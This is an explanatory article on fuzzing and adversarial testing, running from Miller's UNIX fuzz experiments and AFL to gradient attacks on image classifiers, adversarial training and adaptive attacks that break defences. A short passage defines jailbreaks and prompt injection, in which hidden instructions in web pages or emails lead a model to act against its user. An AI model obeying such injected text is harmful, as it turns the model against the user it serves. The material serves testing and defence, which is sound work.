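# Fuzzing and Adversarial Testing of AI Systems

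## What fuzzing is, and what changes when the program is a neural network

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is automated testing that feeds a system many random, mutated or malformed inputs and watches for failures. It began as an easy way to find bugs in ordinary programs. Security engineers adopted it because finding an input that makes a program misbehave is often the first step towards breaking into it. Since the 2000s, researchers have applied it to machine-learning systems, from photograph classifiers to chatbots. Much of this work is called adversarial testing because the tester deliberately searches for inputs that make the system fail.

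Most of these systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training rather than from instructions that somebody wrote, as in a conventional program. This difference matters a good deal for testing, and the reason is easiest to see after looking at how fuzzing works on conventional programs.

### The Wisconsin experiments

Programmers were testing software with junk input long before the practice was called fuzzing. Weinberg (2017), in *fuzz testing and fuzz history*, recalled that programmers in the 1950s routinely ran their programs on punch cards from the trash, which often revealed undesirable behaviour. Some decades later Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of UNIX, fed a single line of 2,000 characters to every program in a standard UNIX directory, and many crashed. According to Douglas McIlroy, whose recollection McVoy (2022) quotes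 on a UNIX history mailing list, the crashes surprised nobody and nobody fixed the programs, on the principle that no real input looks like that.

One night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and noise on the line scattered stray characters through his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed common UNIX utilities, as he recounts in *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* (Miller, 2008). He added the problem to the project list for his graduate operating systems course and called it "fuzz", a word meant to suggest random, unstructured data. Of the three groups of students who tried it, two crashed nothing, and the third, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, crashed or hung about a quarter to a third of the programs they tested on each system.

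*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989; published in a journal in 1990) set out the design. A program called fuzz printed random characters, and another, ptyjig, passed them to utilities that expect a terminal, such as screen editors. The team collected 88 utilities and seven versions of UNIX, but tested only one program on one of those versions. Each non-interactive utility received twelve kinds of stream: three lengths (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bytes), with printable characters only or with control characters too, and with or without the zero byte. A run counted as a crash if the program died and left a memory dump, and as a hang if it appeared to loop forever. Any other run counted as a success, regardless of what the program printed.

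That last rule is an example of an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Miller's group used the same oracle when they repeated the experiment thirty years later. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) reports the second set of figures below.

| Study | System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | DEC VAX | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
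| 1990 | Sun | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| 1990 | HP | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| 1990 | Xenix on i386 | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| 1990 | IBM AIX | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| 1990 | Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 | 19% |

Failure rates were lower in 2020 than in 1990, but they had risen on Linux since 1995, when the group measured 9%, and on MacOS since 2006, when it measured 7%. Harsher tests may explain part of the rise. The 2020 inputs ran to about 100 megabytes, against a maximum of 100 kilobytes in the earlier studies, and nine utilities failed only above the old limit. Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again, none of them for the same reason as before. Programmers had fixed the old bugs but had introduced or missed others of the same few kinds, such as loops that run past the end of a buffer and return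 values that nobody checks.

The group could make such comparisons because in both studies they traced each failure to its cause in the source code wherever they could get it. This tracing, more than the random characters, separated the 1990 paper from the trash decks. One failure in that paper was in csh, a command interpreter. When csh could not find a command, it put the user's text into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine. The routine treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting instruction, so csh crashed when the random text happened to contain one.

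Reviewers at the time were scornful. One suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science because the paper had too little formal prose and too few equations, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from his group. Miller's paper won a prize for dependable computing in 2022.

### The coverage-guided loop

Purely random input is a weak test because most programs reject most of it early. A small program might read a date such as 2024-03-19, check that it is valid, and work out the same day a year later for a renewal notice. Only about one in 12 quadrillion ten-byte strings has eight digits and two hyphens in the right places. A random generator will therefore test the line that rejects bad dates millions of times and almost never reach the code after it.

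Starting from a valid example avoids this problem. The example is called a seed, and an automatic change that turns it into a new test input is called a mutation. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, combines seeds and mutations with a measurement of coverage, meaning how much of a system's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. Before testing, a special compiler inserts small counters into the program. As the program runs, these counters record each jump from one place in the code to another and roughly how often it occurs.

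The loop then goes as follows. AFL picks an input from its collection, which at first holds only the seeds. It mutates the input by flipping bits, adding or subtracting small numbers, overwriting bytes with awkward values such as zero, or deleting and copying whole blocks. It runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or hangs, AFL saves the input for a human to inspect. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, AFL adds the input to the collection, where it becomes material for further mutation. Otherwise AFL throws it away and picks again. With the date program, part of a session might look like this:

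| Input | What happens in the program | What AFL does |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-03-19 | The ordinary path for a valid date | Starts from it (the seed) |
| 2024-03-14 | The same code again | Discards it |
| 2024-03-1x | The branch that rejects a letter | Keeps it |
| 2024-02-19 | The branch for February, with its leap-year rule | Keeps it |
| 2024-02-29 | The program computes 29 February 2025, which does not exist, and crashes | Saves it as a failure |

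Nothing is wrong with the input in the fourth row, 19 February, so a tester who looked only for crashes would have no reason to keep it. AFL keeps it because it reached new code, and a one-character change to it then triggers the bug.

Saving partial progress greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose each mutation replaces one of the ten bytes with a random value. A particular replacement then comes up once in 2,560 tries on average, and two in succession take about 5,000 tries if the fuzzer saves the input with the first change. Otherwise, it would have to make both changes to the seed at once, which takes over three million tries. Real sessions are messier because the fuzzer divides its time among many saved inputs, but saving partial progress still helps because the fuzzer can find the changes one at a time.

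*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) allows a direct comparison of random and coverage-guided fuzzing. The researchers had AI agents rewrite ten Linux utilities from their manuals, then fuzzed the new versions and the human-written originals with both the classic random tools and AFL++, a maintained, coverage-guided descendant of AFL. AFL++ found 17 of the 24 distinct failures and the random tools found 11, with four found by both. Three of the failures found only by the random tools were in `less`, a text viewer that AFL++ could not run. The human-written versions had 19 of the failures and the AI-written versions had 5.

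Coverage feedback shows that an input reached new code, but not what the code is for or whether the output was right. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this core limitation of feedback-driven fuzzing as "adaptivity without semantic grounding".

### No crash and no new code

With a neural network both of the fuzzer's signals nearly vanish.

Code coverage is a poor guide to how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical image classifier turns a photograph into a grid of numbers. Each layer then multiplies its inputs by trained weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, until the last layer produces a score for each possible label. The operations are the same whether the image shows a cat, a bus or static. In the date program, the leap-year rule has its own line, which only some runs reach, but whatever corresponds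 to such a rule in a network is spread across the weights, and every input passes through all of them. One photograph may therefore bring code coverage close to its maximum, and the next thousand add almost nothing. This is largely true of language models too, although some designs send different words through different parts of the network. DeepXplore and TensorFuzz therefore measured the activity of neurons instead of the jumps in the code that AFL measures.

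A more serious difference is that a model tends to return an answer for bad input instead of crashing. A classifier given static will usually return a label, perhaps with high confidence, and a chatbot will return some text for practically any string. The software around the model, such as the code that unpacks an image file, can still crash, and ordinary fuzzers work well there.

Fuzz testers accepted a version of this problem from the start. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a Java compiler that would pass even if it printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin, as long as it did not crash. Shafique and colleagues found a real case in tnftp, a file-transfer program. The original crashed when a faulty library had to handle certain characters. The AI-written version never crashed in this way because it never switched on support for those characters. As a result, it silently discards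 any accented letter the user types. By the crash-or-hang rule it is the better program, even though it would mishandle a file name with an accent. Missing wrong output is tolerable for conventional software, because crashes are common and nearly always bad. For a model, almost all the faults to be found are wrong answers, and the rule misses them all. Testers call the difficulty of telling right output from wrong the oracle problem.

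Failures are also harder to count in a neural network, because no faulty line of code causes a wrong label. Shafique and colleagues could treat many crashing inputs as one failure when a single faulty line caused them all, and a programmer could repair that line. Whether two bad answers from a chatbot are one flaw or two is often a matter of taste. Studies of models therefore tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge deems successful, whereas Miller counted programs. The rate depends on how many tries the tester allows and on who the judge is.

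### Three substitutes for a crash

If the system will not announce its own failures, the tester has to get the verdict from somewhere else. There are three usual sources.

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and looks for disagreement. If two classifiers label a photograph "bus" and a third labels it "ostrich", at least one of them is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. The technique comes from ordinary software testing, and *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), another survey, lists a tool from 2008 that used it to find applications leaking private data. Differential testing misses errors that all the systems share. The study of rewritten utilities reports that four of the five failures in the AI-written programs also occurred in the human-written originals, three of them because both versions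 relied on the same faulty libraries. Someone who only compared the two versions would have seen them agree in those four cases. Models that learned from similar data might well share mistakes too, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes an input in a way that should either leave the answer the same or change it in a known direction, then checks whether it does. For example, if a model rates a film review as negative, it should still do so after someone corrects a typo in the review. Here too, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. But because the test compares the system with itself, a model that is wrong about the original and wrong in the same way about the variant will pass. The tester must also be right about how the change affects the correct answer. Turning an image upside down doesn't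 change the label for a photograph of a cat, but it can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9.

The remaining source is a judge, a person or another model that reads the output and decides whether it passes. For example, a reviewer looks at a chatbot's reply to a request for help with a burglary and marks whether it gave any. For open-ended text there is often no alternative, since two good answers may have hardly a word in common. Human judges are slow and expensive. Model judges are faster, but they make errors of their own, as Shafique and colleagues found when they used AI agents to audit the new programs against their manuals. One auditor reported that grep, a text-search utility, should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, and an agent made that change. The next auditor reread the manual, found that a negative value means no limit, and had the change reversed. A judge may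 also pass something that should fail. After the new version of make, a tool for building software, had been through more than 20 audits and all the tests that the agents had written for it, the researchers tried to build the Linux kernel with it and found that it could build little beyond a simple C program.

### Brittleness

A system is brittle when it fails on inputs that differ from correctly handled ones only in ways that should not matter to the task. The definition has two halves, and a test needs evidence for both: that the system got the original right, and that the difference was irrelevant. It helps to write this down. Let $f$ be the system, $x$ an input whose right answer is $y$, and $N(x)$ the set of harmless variants of $x$. The system is brittle at $x$ if

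$$f(x) = y \quad \text{but} \quad f(x') \neq y \ \text{ for some } x' \text{ in } N(x).$$

A model makes an ordinary error when $f(x) \neq y$. A classifier that cannot tell two similar breeds of dog apart makes ordinary errors, but its answers may not change at all with the lighting. Conversely, a model may score 99% on a standard test even though nearly every input it classifies correctly has a harmless variant that changes its answer. The accuracy score doesn't measure this because the standard test contains only the original inputs.

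Testers can explore $N(x)$ with random noise or with worst-case search. Adding random static to a photograph lets them estimate what fraction of the variants fail, while a worst-case search uses all available information to look for even one that fails. Such a search typically produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

Suppose a photograph has a million harmless variants and the model fails on three of them. A thousand random trials have about a 0.3% chance of finding a failure, while a good search finds one every time. The model is therefore both robust to random noise and easy to fool. Which of these matters depends on whether the inputs will be altered by natural conditions, such as weather, or by an attacker. A failed search is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might have found a failure.

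Language models add another source of randomness because they usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If a reworded prompt fails once, the rewording may not be the cause, so the tester has to run the original and reworded prompts several times each before calling the model brittle.

Many of the failures that fuzzers find are not brittleness in this sense. A string of a hundred thousand random characters is not a harmless variant of any normal input, and an unconstrained search can produce inputs just as far from normal use. Such failures may still be serious, particularly if someone can cause them at will, but they support a narrower conclusion about how the system behaves in everyday work.

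### What the tester can see, and who is attacking

How well a search works depends a good deal on how much access the tester has. White-box testing uses a model's internals, while black-box testing uses only its inputs and outputs. Conventional programs also allow gray-box testing, which falls between the two. AFL is a gray-box fuzzer because its counters record which code ran, but it doesn't analyze what the code does. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, full white-box fuzzing, which uses a program's logic to work out what input would take the other branch, is so laborious that no commonly used fuzzer relies on it.

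Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change in each weight would shift the output, and much the same calculation shows how a small change in each pixel would shift it. A tester who has the weights can therefore calculate a promising mutation, whereas a tester using AFL has to guess. A tester who can access the model only through a website also has to guess, though many black-box attacks produce very good guesses.

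Jailbreaks and prompt injections, two kinds of attack on language models, differ in where the hostile text comes from. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user may be innocent and is often the victim.

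Prompt injection resembles the csh crash of 1990, in which a routine treated part of the user's text as an instruction. Miller, Fredriksen and So had a simple remedy, which was to print the message with a routine that does not interpret it. Language models have no equally reliable way to mark a passage as plain text, because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of words.

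## Image classifiers and small changes to pixels

Spam filters were among the first trained models that people systematically tried to fool. A typical filter of the early 2000s learned a weight for each word from old mail, added up the weights of the words in a new message, and blocked the message if the total reached a threshold. Suppose "prize" adds 2 points, "meeting" subtracts half a point, and the filter blocks anything that scores 1 or more. A message containing "prize" scores 2, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and two other words with the same weight at the bottom, the score drops to 0.5 and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

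Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. They assigned a penalty to each change to a message, computed which changes would get spam past the filter with the lowest total penalty, and worked out how to adjust the filter in anticipation. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied attackers who know less. *Adversarial Learning* proved that an attacker who can only submit messages and see which ones pass can still get around a linear filter with close to the lowest possible penalty, in a manageable number of tries. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how many added words it took to get spam past two real kinds of filter. Adding 30 words got half of the blocked spam through when the attacker could test messages first, and adding 150 or fewer did the same without testing.

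Biggio and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, used the gradient of a model's score, rather than trial and error, to find changes that would fool the model. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, each showing how fast the score would change if that input changed a little. By changing the inputs in the direction that lowered the score, they got malicious PDF files past detectors and made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7.

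The same year, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used a similar search to find the smallest change that would make a deep network mislabel a photograph. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the altered images looked identical to the originals. Many of them also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different photographs, an effect researchers call transfer. These images were the first to be called adversarial examples, and they were clear cases of brittleness.

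### One step along the gradient

The search that Szegedy's team used was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster one, based on an argument about why adversarial examples exist.

The argument starts with a simple model that, like the spam filter, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, the weights have an average size of 0.1 (some positive, some negative), and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The attacker raises every input that has a negative weight and lowers every input that has a positive one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.001, but together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If a positive score means "cat", an image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5 and is no longer labeled "cat".

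Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.1 and the attacker picks the direction of each change by coin toss, the typical shift is about 0.03, and a flip would require a shift about sixteen standard deviations from the average. With $n$ inputs, weights of average size $m$ and a maximum change of $\epsilon$, changes aligned with the weights produce a shift of $\epsilon m n$, while the typical shift from random changes grows only with the square root of $n$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the aligned shift is nearly 400 times as large as the typical random one. Testing with random noise therefore rarely finds the failures that a worst-case search does.

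Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. If so, the gradient at the original image should be a good guide to what happens a short distance away. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

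Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains one slope for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The calculation takes about as long as one ordinary training step.

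In their best-known example, a network called GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a step with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The team also measured how often the step worked on two standard collections, MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck).

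| Model | Test images | $\epsilon$ | Error rate after the step | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer (softmax) classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST changes are visible, at a quarter of the distance from white to black, but people can still read the digits easily. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that on ImageNet the method produced error rates of about 63 to 69% for changes of 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Making the change sixteen times larger therefore made little difference to the error rate, probably because the slopes are accurate only near the starting image and a long step in a straight line soon leaves that region.

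### Repeated steps, and training against them

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself so that it learns to withstand them. The gradient step takes little computation, which made this new defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in training to the original images and half to versions altered by the gradient step, which they recomputed as the network changed. The maxout network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained other copies of the network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rates on digits altered by the gradient step were still 86.2% and 90.4%.

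These numbers measure resistance only to the attack used in training. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports a later finding that networks trained this way resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows more about the network. Training had made the gradient near each image misleading, so following it led attackers in the wrong direction, while changes computed on another network still worked. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) documents the worst case, in which a network's accuracy under stronger attacks drops to nearly zero during one-step training while its accuracy on ordinary images stays high.

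The stronger attack that became standard is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If $\delta^t$ is the total change to the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size, $L$ the loss, $f_\theta$ the network, and $S$ the set of permitted changes, then

$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{S}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x + \delta^{t-1}), y)\right)\right).$$

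The projection, $\operatorname{proj}_S$, moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255, so a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts it at a random point in that range, say 103, and moves it two levels at a time. If lowering the value keeps increasing the network's loss, it goes to 101, 99, 97, 95 and 93. The next step would take it to 91, so the projection sets it to 92. The other 3,071 values in the image are changing too, which may reverse the slope for this one, so the attack recalculates the slope at each step. With 17 permitted levels for each value, a single CIFAR-10 image has around $10^{3780}$ permitted variants.

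Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack at the centre of a general account of what a robust model is. They wrote training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

The inner part, the maximum, represents the attacker's search for the permitted change to a given image that does the most damage on a given network. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights that keep that worst damage, averaged over the training images, as low as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two. The attack alters a batch of images, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly, and the attack on the next batch targets the adjusted network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment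 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the scheme approximates it with projected gradient descent. If this search misses damaging changes that exist, the network still gets a low loss. Random starts and repeated steps make this less likely than in one-step training, but they don't rule it out.

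### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so researchers proposed many alternatives. These included compressing or smoothing the image before classification, shrinking it by a random amount, and adding noise inside the network. Published tests often showed strong resistance to gradient attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The developers of each had claimed it could withstand white-box attack. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of these defences completely and one partially. They released the results in February 2018, before the conference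 met at the end of April.

This is like trying to protect a program against AFL by removing the coverage counters, which would make the fuzzer find fewer bugs without fixing any.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, sorts the ways a gradient can become useless as the 2018 paper did. A defence shatters gradients when it includes an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to the input then usually changes nothing and occasionally causes a jump. Randomized defences give a different gradient every time. A defence that repeatedly feeds the output of one network computation into the next multiplies so many slopes together that the product becomes close to zero or extremely large.

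Athalye and his co-authors found a way to attack each type of defence. For shattered gradients, they ran the real defence when computing the network's answer but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, rounding barely changes an image, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding. For randomized defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws to find a change that worked on most of them. For long chains of computation, they rewrote the problem in terms of other variables so that the attack no longer had to pass a gradient through the whole chain. The only two defences in the group that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and one was the min-max method of Madry's team.

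The researchers also described five signs that something is probably wrong with a test: one-step attacks beat repeated ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed, a larger permitted change doesn't help the attacker, or an attack with no limit on the change still fails sometimes. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Others began to declare a defence sound if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still depend on obfuscation.

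The field learned from this episode that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested. An off-the-shelf attack shows only whether a defence stops attackers who don't know about it. Researchers found this principle easier to accept than to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, without relying on any single trick. Most of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they had typically attacked only one component of a defence with several parts, kept a loss function that no longer measured what the attacker wanted, or stopped searching too early. The same thing has since happened with defences for language models.

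Standardized testing has removed the weakest claims of robustness. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in turn: two improved versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the nearest point at which the label changes, and a black-box attack that changes random squares of the image without using gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and AutoAttack counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The choice of attack can change the score considerably. In the 2025 study of overfitting, one CIFAR-10 network scored 51.31% against fifty steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% against AutoAttack.

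AutoAttack isn't tailored to the defence it tests, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard built around it, also lists the best known robust accuracy, which takes into account any stronger attack that somebody has reported. One model on the leaderboard keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump as signals enter or leave the strongest group. Its robust accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer search. Tramèr's team had attacked another model with the same defence by estimating the gradient from many slightly shifted copies of the image, which reduced that model's robust accuracy to 0.16%.

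### Why small changes work

The linear argument explains why many tiny changes can add up, and it led to a working attack, but it is less certain that it identifies the cause. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also tends to grow with the number of inputs. If a hundred times as many pixels make both the score and the attacker's shift a hundred times as large, the shift is no bigger in proportion to the score. On this view, high dimension alone is not enough, and the explanation also has to involve which weights the model learned.

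There is also experimental evidence against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The networks in question are made of many flat pieces joined at creases, and they are exactly linear within each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents a method for finding every crease along a line between two images. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different ones, and the network had more creases in the direction of the gradient step than in a random direction. These results count against the linear explanation, but the paper's claim that they refute it seems a little strong. A surface can have many shallow creases and still slope steadily one way, and the one-step attack would hardly work as often as it does if the slope at the original image were useless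 to the attacker.

A second family of explanations relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space and very little on how networks work. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose we add random bell-curve noise with a typical size of $\sigma$ per pixel value to a photograph, and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. A theorem then guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of a misclassified image, whatever shape the region of errors has. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about $55\sigma$, because small changes to 3,072 values add up to a large distance. A typical noisy copy is thus about 24 times closer to a misclassified image than to the original photograph.

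This would be hard to fix. By the same mathematics, pushing the errors out from $2.33\sigma$ to $10\sigma$ would require the error rate in noise to fall from 1% to less than one in $10^{23}$, which is too low for random testing to confirm. The theorem implies that any errors must be nearby, but it does not explain transfer, in which two networks make the same errors.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, even on new photographs. They called these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the pixels can reverse them. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, so the network uses these too, and an attacker can change its answer by altering them. Other networks trained on similar photographs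 learn the same patterns, so an attack on one network can transfer to another.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) trained a network on photographs that had been altered to fool another network. The researchers slightly changed each training photograph in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the photographs would still look clear, but the labels would seem meaningless. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original, unaltered test photographs with their correct labels. It scored 63.3%. If adversarial changes were merely quirks of the first network, the second should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

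In a harder version, they shifted every label by one place, so that all the dogs got the label of the next class in the list. Anything the new network learned from the visible shape of a dog would lead it to the wrong answer on real photographs, yet it still scored 43.7% on them. Only the faint change in each training image matched the label the image was given.

Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill* later that year. Goh checked whether visible features had leaked into the experiment, because a change that pushes an image towards "cat" may also make it look slightly more like a cat. He found that leakage could account for part of the result with random labels but little of the result with shifted labels, which is the more important one. Wallace trained a network only on photographs that another network had misclassified, using the mistaken answers as labels. The photographs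 had no adversarial changes, yet the new network did much better than chance on the real test. He saw the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a case of one network copying another through its outputs, which can work for reasons unrelated to attacks.

Nakkiran's reply disputed the title of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". He built adversarial examples that fooled one network but hardly transferred to others. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. The original team accepted that both kinds exist but maintained that standard attacks mostly find features. This view fits the evidence best, since it predicts both the transfer between networks and the result with shifted labels. It also makes the problem harder to solve, because if the faint patterns are useful, a network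 that stops using them should become less accurate on ordinary photographs, and this is what usually happens.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

CIFAR-10 has the longest record. The table shows the best known robust accuracy among each year's RobustBench entries, as of April 2026, against pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Year of entry | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
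|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 entry is the model from Madry's team. Most of the later gains came from larger networks and much more training data, which from 2021 included millions of images made by other AI systems. There are no entries from 2025 or 2026, so the record is about two years old. Models trained without adversarial training have barely improved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many types of image classifier, reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all the models trained without it to below 10%.

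Adaptive attacks still matter, and they have overturned one claim to beat the record. A team added a filter called MeanSparse to the record-holding model. The filter removes small variations in a network's internal signals, and the filtered model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. Other attacks that replaced the filter with a smooth approximation, as in 2018, lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the filter. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, RobustBench records a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, which again moved the filtered model out of first place.

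ImageNet scores are not directly comparable because the usual limit on pixel changes there is half as large, 4 levels out of 255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaderboard's top model at 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on ordinary images. That model also uses MeanSparse, so its true accuracy under attack may be a point or several lower. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report the best published result, 71.0% under AutoAttack, from a network with a billion parameters trained on about a billion images from the web. They reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then using full-size images and a three-step attack for a short final stage.

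Bunzel measured how much accuracy models lose on ordinary images to gain this robustness, a figure that papers on new defences seldom report. He compared 184 of the leaderboard's robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average the robust models were about 8 percentage points less accurate on the main CIFAR-10 track, 9 points on ImageNet and 17 on CIFAR-100. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. Many of the CIFAR comparisons are approximate because nobody had published a figure for exactly the same design, but every ImageNet design matched. The gap has narrowed over the years, but nine points is a large loss of accuracy for someone whose images come from a factory camera that nobody is attacking.

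No practical increase in computing power will close the remaining gap between classifiers and people. Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the CIFAR-10 record, trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at around 90% robust accuracy. Matching people would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimated would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

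To compare the 90% plateau with human performance, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the best network had got wrong. If people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the plateau. The team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed their original class. Some were too ambiguous to call, and in 39% of the 727, most people also chose the network's wrong answer, such as when a horse now looked like another animal. Those failures don't show brittleness, because the change was not harmless. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, but the gap is still about 17 points.

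That estimate is based on three people who knew what the study was about. The comparison also favors them, as the team acknowledged in a footnote, because the attack searched only for changes that would fool the network.

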